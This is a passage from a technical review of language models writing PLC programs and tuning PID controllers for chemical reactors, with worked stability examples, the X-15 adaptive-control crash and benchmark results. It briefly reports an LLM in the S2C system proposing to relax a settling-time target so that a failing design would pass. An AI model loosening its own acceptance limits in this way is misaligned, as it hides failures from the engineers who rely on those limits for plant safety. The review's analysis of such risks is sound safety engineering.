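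Agents4PLC had the LLM write the properties from the specification without seeing the code, and the LLM misread the signal the same way again. One property requires `Received` to be TRUE whenever the program opens the gripper before the task is complete, and the program satisfies this property.

The model checker could miss a gripper that never opens because, as in the tank example, it had no model of the equipment and let `Received` take either value at any time. It therefore included runs in which `Received` is TRUE while the workpiece is still in the gripper, and in those runs the gripper opens. If an engineer had used the checker to find out whether the gripper can ever open, the result would have been yes. A live test can miss the fault in the same way if the tester forces `Received` to TRUE and watches the gripper open.

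To find the fault, the checker needs one more rule, stating that `Received` stays FALSE until the gripper has opened. It would then report that the gripper can never open. But an engineer who understands the sensor well enough to write that rule would probably spot the mistake in the program anyway.

PLCWorld recorded no safety violation in these runs, because a gripper that fails to release its workpiece harms nobody. A similar error could be dangerous if a reactor trip closed the feed valve only after the flow transmitter showed that the feed had stopped. At 110 °C, the valve would stay open because feed was still flowing, and the reactor would keep heating up. If the operator's alarm depended on the same misreading, only the relief valve would be left to protect the reactor.

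Kim and colleagues give this as one example and do not know how common it is. About 73% of the 3,331 bad runs in their failure analysis missed a deadline, but the records aren't enough to determine how many of those runs were stuck in a circle like this one.

### From factory machines to chemical plants

PLCWorld contains no chemical process. Its grippers and conveyors mostly move between a few distinct states, whereas a reactor's temperature drifts, responds late and can run away. PLCWorld also does not compare its simulated devices with measurements from real ones. The test conditions stay within each task's permitted operating range, so passing them does not show how a program would respond to a burnt-out thermocouple or a seized valve.

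Other features make the results too pessimistic for current use. In the direct runs, each model wrote the whole program in one attempt, without compiling or testing it. All six models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, which would probably do better, especially if they could work on the program over many steps. The most useful missing experiment would let such a model run its program against the simulator and correct it. The model would very likely notice a gripper that never opens, but it would not learn about faults that the simulator leaves out.

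The specifications, on the other hand, are better than many plants could supply. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an LLM assistant that wrote programs for a real machine that sorts metal discs by colour. The assistant had the list of signals, their labels and parts of existing programs, but the researchers also had to explain where the magazines stood, what their sensors meant and in which order the discs passed the actuators. The generated program then ran on the machine, although the paper gives no success rate. An LLM given only a signal list for a reactor would have to guess the same kinds of facts.

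None of the tests on continuous processes runs a generated safety program against a simulated plant in this way. SemaPLC's 65 project tasks concern process plants, but their inputs follow fixed scenarios. In *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (Luna Rueda, Hellgardt and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 designed and wrote the controller for a simulated gas preheater, in which pressure and temperature affect each other. The controller ran against the simulation without manual changes to the generated code. The study covered only this case, and the controller was written in Python, a general-purpose language, with no interlocks or trips.

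In two other studies, the LLM makes decisions during operation instead of writing a program. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) lets an LLM propose changes to a simulated distillation process and bases its safety argument on a gate with fixed rules. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a well-known simulation of a chemical plant with a reactor, a separator and a stripper. Built-in interlocks shut this plant down when the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa or 175 °C.

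The Tennessee Eastman simulation could be used to test generated trip logic, much as PLCWorld tests generated programs. Researchers could switch off the built-in interlocks, have an LLM write replacements from a safety requirements specification, and count how often the plant passes its limits. They would have to add failed sensors and stuck valves, because the 13 scenarios in the existing study include neither.

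## How automated controller tuning fails

Many control loops need no new program, because the controller already contains a tested PID block and an engineer only has to supply its settings. *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (Pachner, Otta et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in which 97% of the regulatory loops used PID. Engineers still tune most such loops by hand, changing the set point, looking at the response and adjusting a setting. Automatic methods have existed for decades, and language models are the newest. The older methods failed in well-documented ways, usually because the plant differed from what the method assumed, and language models have to tune the same plants.

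### PID action and a simple process model

A PID controller works from the error e, the gap between the measurement and the set point:

valve change = Kc × (e + accumulated e / Ti + Td × rate of change of e)

The three settings are the controller gain Kc, the integral time Ti and the derivative time Td. With Kc = 3 and proportional action alone, the reactor's cooling valve opens by 3% for every degree above 80 °C. Proportional action leaves a lasting error, because the valve moves away from its usual position only while an error exists. Integral action keeps moving the valve until the error is gone. Derivative action responds to how fast the temperature is changing and slows that change.

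Three numbers describe many processes well enough for tuning. Suppose the cooling loop has a process gain K of 0.667 °C per 1% of valve opening, a time constant τ of 204 seconds and a dead time L of 84 seconds. If the valve opens by 10%, the temperature doesn't change for 84 seconds. It then falls by 4.2 °C over the next 204 seconds, which is 63% of the eventual 6.7 °C fall.

The dead time causes most of the difficulty, because the controller keeps acting for 84 seconds before its first correction has any effect. Pachner and colleagues point out that without dead time, no finite gain can destabilize a process with one time constant.

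### How automatic methods choose settings

Ziegler and Nichols published their tuning rules in the 1940s. In one of their two tests, an engineer uses proportional action alone and slowly raises the gain until the measurement oscillates steadily. *Model-free practical PI-Lead control design by ultimate sensitivity principle* (2025) calls this gain the ultimate gain, Ku, and explains that the oscillations grow if the gain goes any higher. For proportional control, the rules set the controller gain, Kc, to half of Ku. With integral action added, they set Kc to 0.45 Ku and the integral time, Ti, to the oscillation period divided by 1.2.

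Few operators would want to bring an exothermic reactor to the edge of instability. The relay autotuner, which *PID Tuning via Desired Step Response Curve Fitting* (2025) credits to Åström and Hägglund (1984), gets nearly the same information from a limited swing. It switches the valve between two positions each time the temperature crosses the set point. If the valve moves h either side of its usual position and the temperature swings by a either side of the set point, the estimate is

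Ku = 4h / (πa),

a formula that *Simulation work on Fractional Order PIλ Control Strategy for speed control* (2014) applies to a motor. In the cooling loop, a relay of ±10% makes the temperature swing by 0.667 × 10 × (1 − e^(−84/204)), or 2.25 °C, which gives a Ku of 5.7. The true value is 6.7. The formula treats the relay's square wave as a sine wave, and here the resulting error is on the cautious side.

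Adaptive controllers keep changing their settings while the plant runs. Some estimate a process model and recalculate the settings from it. Others compare the plant's response with the desired response from a reference model and adjust the settings to reduce the difference. A third kind raises the gain until oscillation appears and then lowers it.

Pachner and colleagues' own method, SPIN, resembles the third kind, although it needs a set-point step for each adjustment. It counts how often the response winds around its settling point in three frequency bands, then lowers the gain of any band that rings too much and raises the gains of those that passed. As a result, the settings end up cycling around the edge of the acceptable range. At the end of one illustrated run, all three counts were over their limits, some only slightly, and the last settings to meet every limit came 81 iterations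 earlier. A plant using such a method would want to save the last good settings and return to them when tuning stops.

### A correct tuning that becomes unstable

Suppose the cooling loop uses proportional control only. If the valve moves in a sine wave of frequency ω (in radians per second), the process multiplies the size of the wave by K / √(1 + (ωτ)²) and delays it by an angle of ωL + arctan(ωτ). When a correction arrives half a cycle late, the error has already changed sign, so the correction pushes the temperature further in the direction it is going. The oscillation sustains itself if the swing also comes back at its original size:

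ωL + arctan(ωτ) = π

Ku × K / √(1 + (ωτ)²) = 1

For L = 84 and τ = 204, the first equation gives ω = 0.0214, or one cycle every 294 seconds. The second gives Ku = 4.475 / 0.667 = 6.71. The Ziegler-Nichols rule sets the controller gain to half of this, or about 3.4.

Later the plant runs with less cooling water. The water takes longer to travel through the pipes, and each 1% of valve opening has a different effect on the temperature than before.

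| Process | Period at the limit | Ku | Controller gain as a share of Ku |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tuned | 294 s | 6.71 | 50% |
| Process gain up 20% | 294 s | 5.59 | 60% |
| Dead time doubled | 537 s | 3.88 | 86% |
| Both changes | 537 s | 3.24 | 104% |

With both changes, the loop is unstable, even though the original test was accurate and the engineer applied the rule correctly. The swings grow slowly, by about 9% per cycle, so a 1 °C swing takes almost five hours to reach 15 °C.

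To avoid tuning at only one operating point, engineers usually test at several and store a set of values for each, a method called gain scheduling. Testing at several points is not enough if only one set of values is kept. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), which uses PID controllers to guide a learning system, runs a relay test at eight operating points but keeps only the settings from the middle one. If the cooling loop's middle point resembled the first row of the table and one end resembled the last, that procedure would result in the unstable setting.

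An engineer can also tune for the worst case, with a gain of 1.6, but control is then weaker the rest of the time. Under normal conditions, a disturbance that would raise the temperature by 10 °C with the valve fixed leaves a lasting error of 4.8 °C at this gain, compared with 3.1 °C at a gain of 3.36. An automatic search that only minimizes the error raises the gain instead. According to *PID Tuning via Desired Step Response Curve Fitting*, such searches lead to excessive gains and poor robustness unless the designer constrains them.

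Lowering a controller's gains can make a process less safe. Pachner and colleagues limit SPIN to processes that settle on their own, because reducing all the gains together can destabilize a loop where material accumulates, such as one controlling the level in a tank. A reactor close to runaway also needs a minimum controller gain to stay at its operating point.

### Valves that stick or run out of travel

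A worn or tightly packed valve may not move until the controller's signal has changed by several percent, and then it jumps. AIChE's *Empirical Process Control* describes one such valve in a flow loop with a target of 80 gallons a minute. The flow is stuck at 75, so the controller keeps raising its output. When the valve finally moves, it opens to 38% and the flow jumps to 90. The controller then closes the valve until the flow is back at about 75, where the valve sticks again.

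Power Magazine attributes this stick-slip cycle to integral action combined with a sticky valve. An autotuner that treats every oscillation as a sign of excessive gain will lower the gain, which leaves the valve sticking and may make the oscillation worse. An expert answering a reader's question in Control Global attributes a steady oscillation to a faulty valve if it shrinks when the gain is raised. If the cause were a tuning fault of the kind in the table, raising the gain would make the oscillation grow.

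Lost motion in a valve linkage also distorts relay tests. If the cooling valve has 4% lost motion, a relay command of ±10% moves it by only ±8%. The temperature swing shrinks to 1.8 °C, and the formula gives a Ku of 7.1, which is above the true limit for a healthy valve. When technicians later repair the linkage, the loop becomes more responsive than the test predicted.

*Oscillatory Control Loops* cites a 1999 survey in which valve problems made 30% of the loops in Canadian paper mills oscillate. An engineer can check for these problems before tuning by switching the loop to manual, changing the controller output in small steps and seeing whether the valve follows. If mechanical repair doesn't fix the lost motion, AIChE suggests a positioner, a small controller that measures the valve stem's position and corrects it.

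Integral windup can occur even with a healthy valve, because the valve can't open beyond 100%. Suppose the cooling loop has integral action with the Ziegler-Nichols settings, a gain of 3.0 and an integral time of 245 seconds. On a hot afternoon, the valve is fully open and the temperature stays 5 °C too high for half an hour. The integral term grows by 3.7% a minute, or 111% in total, without any effect on the valve. When the weather changes and the temperature drops to 5 °C below the set point, the controller output is still about 180%. At that error, full cooling continues for about another 20 minutes, which could produce the cold reactor from the HAZOP, in which reactant collects without reacting.

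Controllers prevent windup by stopping the integral term from accumulating when the valve reaches a limit, or by calculating that term from the valve's actual position. A tuner also needs to detect these limits, because changes in the controller's output don't affect the temperature while the valve is fully open. An algorithm that learns from data collected during that time may estimate a process gain near zero and raise the controller gain to compensate. The simplest protection is to suspend learning whenever the valve is at a limit.

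### Loops that interact and measurements with noise

A tuner usually adjusts one loop at a time, but the process it measures includes every other loop that is running. In a common arrangement called a cascade, the reactor's temperature controller sets the target for an inner controller, which regulates the cooling-water flow. Retuning the flow loop changes the process that the temperature controller acts on, so its old settings may no longer be suitable. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* follows the standard order for cascades, tuning the inner loop first and then the outer loop with the inner one running.

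Loops can also disturb each other, for example when two of them share a cooling-water supply. Retuning them one at a time may then shift the oscillation between them without ending it. Power Magazine gives a simple test, which is to put any one of the loops in manual. If the loops are disturbing each other, the oscillation stops in all of them. Engineers can then make one loop much slower than the other, or use a single controller that handles both together.

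Noise matters most for derivative action. For a full PID controller, the Ziegler-Nichols rules give the cooling loop a gain of about 4 and a derivative time of 37 seconds. If the temperature reading flickers by 0.1 °C between two scans half a second apart, the controller calculates a change of 0.2 °C per second and moves the valve by 4 × 37 × 0.2, or about 30%. Filtering the measurement prevents this but adds delay, so the engineer has to include the filter when tuning. In a relay test, noise near the set point can make the relay switch back and forth. The motor example avoids this by using separate switching points for on and off.

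### Adaptive controllers with too little to learn from

Data from a loop that holds its set point well contain very little information about the process. Suppose the cooling valve has been at 40% and the reactor at 80 °C all week. These data fit a process gain of 0.667 if the reactor would settle at 106.7 °C without cooling, but they fit a gain of 0.2 equally well if it would settle at 88 °C. A tuner that used 0.2 would calculate a Ku of 22 and set the controller gain to 11, far above the true limit of 6.7.

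In the late 1970s, researchers proved that several adaptive controllers were stable if the designer knew certain facts about the structure of the process. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when that knowledge is slightly wrong. The controller's design accounted for the main part of their simulated process, which had a time constant of one second, but omitted a well-damped part about 15 times faster. Real equipment always has some fast behaviour that the model omits. The controller's initial settings would have been stable if they had stayed fixed.

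| Set point | Disturbance in the measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant plus a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second | None | Unstable |
| Constant plus a sine wave at 8 radians per second | None | No instability seen |
| Constant | Sine wave at 16.1 radians per second | Unstable |
| Constant | Sine wave at 8 radians per second | Settles, then becomes unstable |
| Zero | Constant offset | Settles, then becomes unstable |

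At 16.1 radians per second, the process delays the wave by half a cycle, which is the condition for oscillation derived above. The last two rows are more troubling because they don't depend on a particular frequency. The controller adjusts each setting by multiplying the error by a measured signal and accumulating the product. If the error contains a × sin(ωt) and the signal contains c × sin(ωt), the product averages ac/2, which is never negative, so the setting drifts by ac/2 every second while the disturbance lasts.

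The output looks normal until the drifting setting crosses the stability limit. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving the disturbance makes the failure take four times as long to occur but does not prevent it. A plant could easily complete its acceptance tests before the failure occurs.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded in a 1983 report that adaptive control algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other control methods. In their 1985 paper of the same title, they accepted the algorithms where a plant could switch to a known stable backup controller or had other "safety nets".

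Karl Johan Åström, one of the two inventors of the relay autotuner, offered a different diagnosis in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. A constant set point provides enough information to determine one setting, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could drift along a line of equally good combinations. Varying the set point in a slow, large enough sine wave would determine both. Åström summed up his advice for cases where that isn't possible as "don't fit a model to bad data". He recommended monitoring how informative the signals are, and adding test signals or switching off adaptation when they aren't informative enough.

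Rohrs and colleagues reasonably answered that added excitation may protect against only a very small modelling error. Deliberate disturbances also have drawbacks in a plant with a hazardous reaction. Switching off adaptation is the more attractive remedy there, and it works for any tuner. The loop keeps its settings until someone decides to run a test.

### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. Its control surfaces had a strong effect in dense air and almost none at the top of its flight. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which raised its gain until the system began to oscillate slightly and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers the controller's 65 flights. Pilots generally rated the MH-96 as highly as the fixed-gain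 system in the other two aircraft, and NASA considered it superior for flights out of the atmosphere.

It also had several of the weaknesses already described:

- Electrical noise, turbulence and rapid pilot commands could all look like the start of an oscillation, so the controller lowered its gain when the pilot needed it most.
- Lost motion in the mechanical linkage hid small oscillations. On re-entry, the surfaces regained their effect before the gain came down from its maximum.
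- Large commands saturated the electronics, which masked the oscillation that the controller was watching for. It then raised the gain further and made the loop unstable.
- The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll. On two flights, pitch control used up all the available movement, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took this aircraft to about 266,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight. One minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin on the way down. Adams recovered from the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed.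 The aircraft started to break up after another 17 seconds, and Adams was killed.

Barshi and colleagues blame the electrical disturbance, not the controller, for starting the accident, and think that ground control could probably have saved the flight by aborting it when the first malfunctions appeared. But they attribute the break-up to the loads from the controller's oscillation, which they conclude would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched the controller off when he took manual control, as the procedure required. He was under an extremely high workload at the time. Control room operators can also be overloaded, so a safeguard that depends on them remembering to switch off a failing controller is weak.

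In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight, assuming that one control surface had lost 80% of its effect. The simulated aircraft went out of control with the MH-96 but completed the flight with a modern adaptive controller. The modern controller accounts for the limits of the control surfaces and does not adapt to the part of the error that those limits cause. Their claim that it would have flown every X-15 mission safely is too strong, because the 80% loss is a guess and the simulation did not reproduce every event. The simulation still suggests that designers have learned how to handle saturation.

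Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) write in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* that the X-15 crash was still the only aerospace accident in which a crew died in a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

### From a bad setting to a demand on the trip

The unstable cooling loop shows how a tuning error can reach the protection layers. The temperature swings stop growing because the valve can only move between fully closed and fully open. If the valve normally sits at 50%, the swings level off at roughly 16 °C either side of 80 °C. The temperature then peaks at about 96 °C every nine minutes, just above the alarm at 95 °C and well below the trip at 110 °C. The swings might be worse in a real reactor, because its reaction speeds up as it gets hotter.

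The oscillation causing the upset would also set off that alarm about 80 times in an operator's 12-hour shift. Most operators would silence it, and the reactor would lose a protection layer that the analysts credited with a tenfold risk reduction.

If the swings were larger, the loop itself would become an initiating cause of demands on the trip. The analysts assumed one loop failure every ten years, but an automatic tuner that runs every week has many more chances to cause one. Frequent shutdowns also tempt operators to bypass the trip. If they bypass it for 1% of the year, less than four days, its average PFD rises from 0.005 to about 0.015, which moves it from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The true figure would be worse, because people bypass a trip when the loop is behaving badly and demands are most likely.

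Bad tuning can also leave less time to respond than the designers allowed. If an oscillating loop drives the temperature up at 10 °C a minute instead of 1 °C, the operator has 90 seconds between the alarm and the trip instead of 15 minutes. The feed valve still closes within its five seconds, during which the temperature rises by less than 1 °C. But a thermocouple with a 30-second lag would read about 5 °C too low, so the feed would not stop until the reactor was near 116 °C, and someone has to check that the vessel can tolerate that temperature.

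If it can, and if demands on the trip are no more frequent than the analysts assumed, the trip should protect the reactor from any setting the tuner chooses. The X-15 had no separate protection, because Adams had to recover with the same tail surfaces the failing controller was moving. To keep the trip separate, a plant should give the tuner no write access to the safety system. It should also confine the tuner to a fixed range of settings and restore the last good ones when an oscillation persists.

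## Language models that tune PID controllers

In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, Shou, Hong and colleagues at Zhejiang University tested language models on 200 simulated processes in July 2026. One of these processes has the same gain, time constant and dead time as the example cooling loop. The models retuned loops much as plant engineers do, by checking the response, changing the settings and checking again. The loop still uses an ordinary PID controller, and the model supplies only its three gains.

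### Eight tries in a simulator

Half of the processes are first-order, with one time constant, and half are second-order, with two. All have dead time, from 1 to 200 seconds, and all start with deliberately faulty gains. The tuning works as follows:

1. A simulator raises the set point by one unit and records the response for 4,000 seconds.
2. Fixed code calculates eight measures of the response. They include the settling time, the accumulated error and the overshoot, which is how far the measurement passes the set point as a share of the step. The code also adds a diagnosis in words, such as insufficient damping.
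3. The model receives these results, the present gains, the dead time, the desired style of tuning and ten worked examples. It does not receive the process gain or the time constants. It answers with three new gains.
4. The simulator runs the new gains. It accepts them if the response settles within 5% of the set point, overshoots by less than 15% and ends with an error below 1%.
5. If the gains fail, the model receives the new response and tries again, up to eight times in all.

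| Model | Accepted at the first try | Accepted within eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 71.0% | 83% |
| Qwen3-0.6B as released | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B trained on examples | 86.5% | 95% |
| Qwen3-0.6B after further training with rewards | 94.0% | 95% |

DeepSeek and Qwen3.7-Plus are large models that run on their suppliers' computers. Within eight tries, DeepSeek succeeded on 75% of the first-order processes and 79% of the second-order ones, while Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded on 89% and 77%. Both ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

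Changing the prompt can greatly affect how often tuning succeeds. DeepSeek's success rate on first-order processes rose from 75% to 89% when the prompt gave only three headline measures and no diagnoses. On second-order processes, leaving out the diagnoses lowered its success rate from 79% to 62%. A plant that edits its prompt would therefore have to repeat its tests.

### A small model trained on a formula

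Qwen3-0.6B has 0.6 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor, so a plant could keep it on site and control which version it runs. As released, the model was nearly useless for tuning. After a failed attempt, it repeated the same three gains in every later round. In 25 of its 31 successes, the gains exactly matched those in the prompt's examples.

Shou and colleagues first trained it on 40,000 tuning cases with correct answers. They then had it propose four sets of gains per case and scored each set:

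| Proposed gains | Score |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, wrong sign or unstable | −1 |
| Stable but not accepted | −0.5 to 0 |
| Stable and accepted | 0.5 to 1 |

This scheme always ranks an unstable setting last, however fast its response. The second round of training helped mainly on second-order processes, where success at the first try rose from 79% to 96%. It also made the model's settings more conservative, with less integral action, which increased the accumulated error in 125 of the 200 cases.

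The scores shape the model only during training. It can still propose an unstable setting later, so the plant still needs the acceptance test. Longer training also made the model worse. On a separate set of 200 processes, its first-try success rate fell from a peak of 54.5% at step 100 to 19.0% by step 800. These checks used a compressed version of the model, which partly explains the low figures. Shou and colleagues kept the version from step 100.

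### The classical rule on the same processes

The correct answers in the training data came from internal model control (IMC), a tuning rule from the 1980s. For a first-order process with gain K, time constant τ and dead time L, it gives

Kc = (τ + L/2) / (K × (λ + L/2)), Ti = τ + L/2, Td = τL / (2τ + L).

The engineer chooses λ, and a larger value makes the loop slower and more robust. Shou and colleagues' balanced setting for the cooling loop makes λ twice the dead time, or 168 seconds. The rule then gives a controller gain of 1.76, an integral time of 246 seconds and a derivative time of 35 seconds.

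They published the accumulated error for four processes, and a lower figure is better:

| Process | Faulty start | IMC rule | DeepSeek | Qwen3.7-Plus | Small model, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, long dead time (the cooling loop) | 438 | 215 | 237 | 402 | 236 |
| First-order, shorter dead time | 185 | 93 | 99 | 102 | 106 |
| Second-order, long dead time | 626 | 176 | 199 | 260 | 196 |
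| Second-order, shorter dead time | 33 | 16 | 30 | 24 | 18 |

The simulator accepted all the retuned gains, but the rule had the lowest error every time. The rule has an advantage because it uses the process gain and time constants, which the models did not receive. The models also had some help, because the faulty gains were altered IMC gains, and in these four cases at least one of the three was still at its IMC value. For the second-order process with a long dead time, only the integral gain was wrong, and DeepSeek changed only that one. A badly tuned loop in a real plant is unlikely to have two correct gains out of three.

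The larger difficulty is that rejecting bad gains safely requires a simulator, which needs a process model. An engineer who has that model can put its parameters straight into the IMC rule. Without a simulator, every try, including the failed ones, disturbs the real plant. Eight tries of 4,000 seconds each would take almost nine hours. Language models could be more useful for processes that no simple rule fits, such as strongly nonlinear ones, but Shou and colleagues leave those to future work.

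### A request for aggressive tuning

Shou and colleagues also asked DeepSeek for a more aggressive tuning of the cooling loop and gave it examples with a smaller λ. After eight rounds, DeepSeek's gains still produced an overshoot of 45.8%, and the simulator rejected them. If an operator raised the reactor's set point from 40 to 80 °C, an overshoot of that size would take the temperature to about 98 °C, past the alarm at 95 °C. With an overshoot at the 15% limit, the temperature would peak at 86 °C. The aggressive gains didn't even reduce the accumulated error, which was 250, compared with 237 for the balanced request.

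The rejected aggressive gains would also leave little room for change in the process. The loop would reach the edge of instability if the process gain rose by about 23% or if the dead time doubled. Doubling the dead time and raising the process gain by 20%, the combination that made the Ziegler-Nichols setting unstable, also makes the loop unstable with these gains, but it remains stable with DeepSeek's balanced gains.

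Some common checks would miss this weakness. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that a loop can tolerate before its oscillations stop dying down. The aggressive setting has a phase margin of about 52°, and the training scores give full marks for stability above 45°. But its gain margin, the factor by which the process gain can rise before the same thing happens, is only 1.23. The acceptance test calculates neither margin and rejected these gains for their overshoot on one undisturbed process, so it could accept others with a modest overshoot and a small margin.

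Language models tend to choose high gains in other work too. In Noor's bachelor's thesis, *Large language model assisted interactive design of PID controllers* (2026), the gains were often high and varied between repeated runs. The overview *When control meets large language models* (2026) includes an example in which gains from DeepSeek-R1 produce about 20% overshoot, which would fail the 15% limit.

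### Language models that act during operation

A language model can work on a running loop by moving the valve directly or by adjusting the PID gains from time to time. Wen, Roberts and colleagues compared the two methods in *An experiment of using a large language model to control a water tank system* (2026). According to Shou and colleagues, the model failed to regulate the tank when it controlled the process directly. When it adjusted a PID controller, the response improved in normal operation, but the adjustments became irregular when the measurement drifted for a long time.

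A drifting sensor produces an error that no choice of gains can remove. A tuner that keeps adjusting the gains can therefore add a control fault to the sensor fault. The safer response is to stop tuning and call a technician.

Two other experiments are more favourable to direct control. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) reports workable control of greenhouse temperature with a fan and a heater. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a model regulated two heaters about as well as a PID controller. However, the researchers paused the emulated process for 30 seconds at each decision to give the model time to answer, which would be impossible with a real exothermic reactor. Their first trials on real heaters had variable delays and poor repeatability. Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, calls direct deployment in safety-critical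 plants unacceptable.

Adjusting the gains is a more promising use, because the PID controller keeps running on its last settings if the model is slow or unavailable. *Agentic AI for Real-Time Adaptive PID Control of a Servo Motor* (2025) tried this on a real motor and confined the gains to a safe range. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) recommends the same arrangement, with the language model as a slow supervisor above a fast, certified controller.

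Du and Chan treat a wrong answer from the language model as a disturbance of limited size. If the underlying loop tolerates such disturbances, its error stays within a bound that grows with the size of the disturbance. They present this as a template for proofs and call the lack of actual stability proofs the field's central open problem. The argument requires a limit on the size of the disturbance. Restricting the gains to a fixed range can provide one, but only if the loop is stable throughout that range.

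### Leaving the numbers to a solver

Several systems use a language model to set up the tuning problem and conventional software to do some or all of the calculation. In *ControlAgent* (2024), an early example by Guo, Keivan and colleagues, an LLM chose the controller settings and revised them after Python code calculated the loop's stability and margins.

In Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Control Scientist*, the LLM no longer does. It translates the written requirements into numerical limits, writes the controller code, and decides which range of settings to search and how to score them. A numerical optimiser then searches that range by running simulations. Wang and colleagues compared their system with ControlAgent and with PIDtune, a conventional tuning tool, on 50 cases of each type:

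| Type of process | AI Control Scientist | ControlAgent | PIDtune |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, stable | 98% | 98% | 56% |
| Second-order, stable | 98% | 98% | 82% |
| First-order, unstable | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Second-order, unstable | 90% | 74% | 12% |
| With dead time | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Higher-order | 74% | 54% | 50% |

The optimiser helps most on the difficult processes. PIDtune's low scores are hard to interpret, because in ControlAgent's original experiments it received only one of the requirements, the phase margin. If Wang and colleagues ran it the same way, it failed requirements it had not been given. PIDtune passed every case on processes with dead time, the type closest to the cooling loop.

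Whether a controller passes in simulation also depends on what the simulation includes. In Wang and colleagues' worked example, the controller makes a process that naturally takes several seconds to respond settle in 0.1 seconds. To do this after an ordinary set-point step, the controller output would have to reach well over 100 times its final value, which no valve could deliver. Their method can include limits on the output, but the final checks in this example cover only overshoot, settling time and remaining error.

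Chen, Li and Shu (2026), in *Structure from Reasoning, Numbers from Search*, reach a similar division of labour for interacting loops, using a system of tanks with two pumps. The language models helped work out the structure of the problem but were poor at finding the best gains.

*From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes S2C, the system with the strongest guarantee. The LLM turns a request such as "reject disturbances effectively" into numerical targets. A mathematical solver then looks for a controller and, if it finds one, also returns a proof that the loop is stable and that disturbances are never amplified beyond a stated factor. With GPT-5, S2C found a stable controller for all 14 benchmark problems, while a single run of the solver found one for 57% of them.

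The certificate covers only the properties given to the solver to prove. In one worked case, the request specified an overshoot below 10%. The first design overshot by 93.9%, and the sixth still overshot by 34.2%, although it met the targets for settling time and disturbances. The system measures overshoot but does not enforce a limit on it. GPT-5 correctly identified that this type of controller design can't limit overshoot directly, and recommended accepting the result or changing the method.

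The LLM in S2C can also relax the targets when a design fails. In the same case, it proposed extending the settling-time target from 16 to 17 seconds. This is reasonable in a research tool, but in a plant the limit may come from the time an operator needs to respond. The LLM must not be able to change such a limit to make a design pass.

### Which failures the studies tested

| System | Conditions tested | Conditions left out | Basis of the assurance |
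|---|---|---|---|
| Shou and colleagues | Long dead times, one or two time constants | Valve limits, noise, errors in the process model, interacting loops | Acceptance test in a simulator |
| *ControlAgent* | Dead time, unstable and higher-order processes | Sticking valves, drifting sensors, changes after tuning | Calculated checks on the LLM's settings |
| Wang and colleagues | The same types of process, with harder cases | Sticking valves, drifting sensors, changes after tuning | Numerical search and simulation |
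| Li and colleagues (S2C) | Disturbances, unstable processes, up to two control inputs | Valve limits, errors in the process model | The solver's proof for the stated model |

The assurance in all of these systems comes from a calculation on a process model, not from the language model, and the real plant may not match that process model. For example, a proof for a cooling loop with 84 seconds of dead time does not cover the same loop when low water flow has raised the dead time to 168 seconds. The water-tank experiment is the only one here known to have tested a drifting sensor, and its tuner performed badly.

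### Conditions for putting new gains into service

A laboratory study offers a good starting point for a plant's own rules. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, used LLMs to tune a line that winds thin material from one roll to another. A filter tests every proposed change in simulation and lets it through only if it meets three conditions:

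- The control signals and their rates of change stay within fixed limits.
- The overall performance improves.
- The worst error stays within a tolerance when the process differs from the model by a stated amount.

The system also prepares to return to the previous settings. On the laboratory line, tension errors fell by 55.7% and speed errors by 82.4%.

A plant would need to tighten two parts of this filter. The published formula combines tracking error, overshoot and settling time into one number, so an improvement in one can hide a worse result in another. If the settling time falls from 600 to 500 seconds while the overshoot rises from 10% to 40%, the combined number improves. Separate limits for each measure, as in Shou and colleagues' acceptance test, prevent this. The filter also relies on a simulation model built by an LLM agent. If the model leaves out the dead time, the filter tests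 every proposed setting on a process without dead time, so an engineer should check the model against plant data.

For the cooling loop, an engineer would first set a minimum and a maximum for each gain and store these limits where the LLM can't change them. The minimum guards against runaway. In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) say that language models do poorly in specialised work partly because their tasks are hard to bound.

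The proposed gains should then pass a fixed set of simulations:

- the process as measured, and the worst combination the plant expects, such as a 20% higher process gain with twice the dead time
- a change in set point and a loss of cooling capacity
- a valve that reaches its limit, and one that sticks
- realistic noise, and a sensor that drifts or freezes

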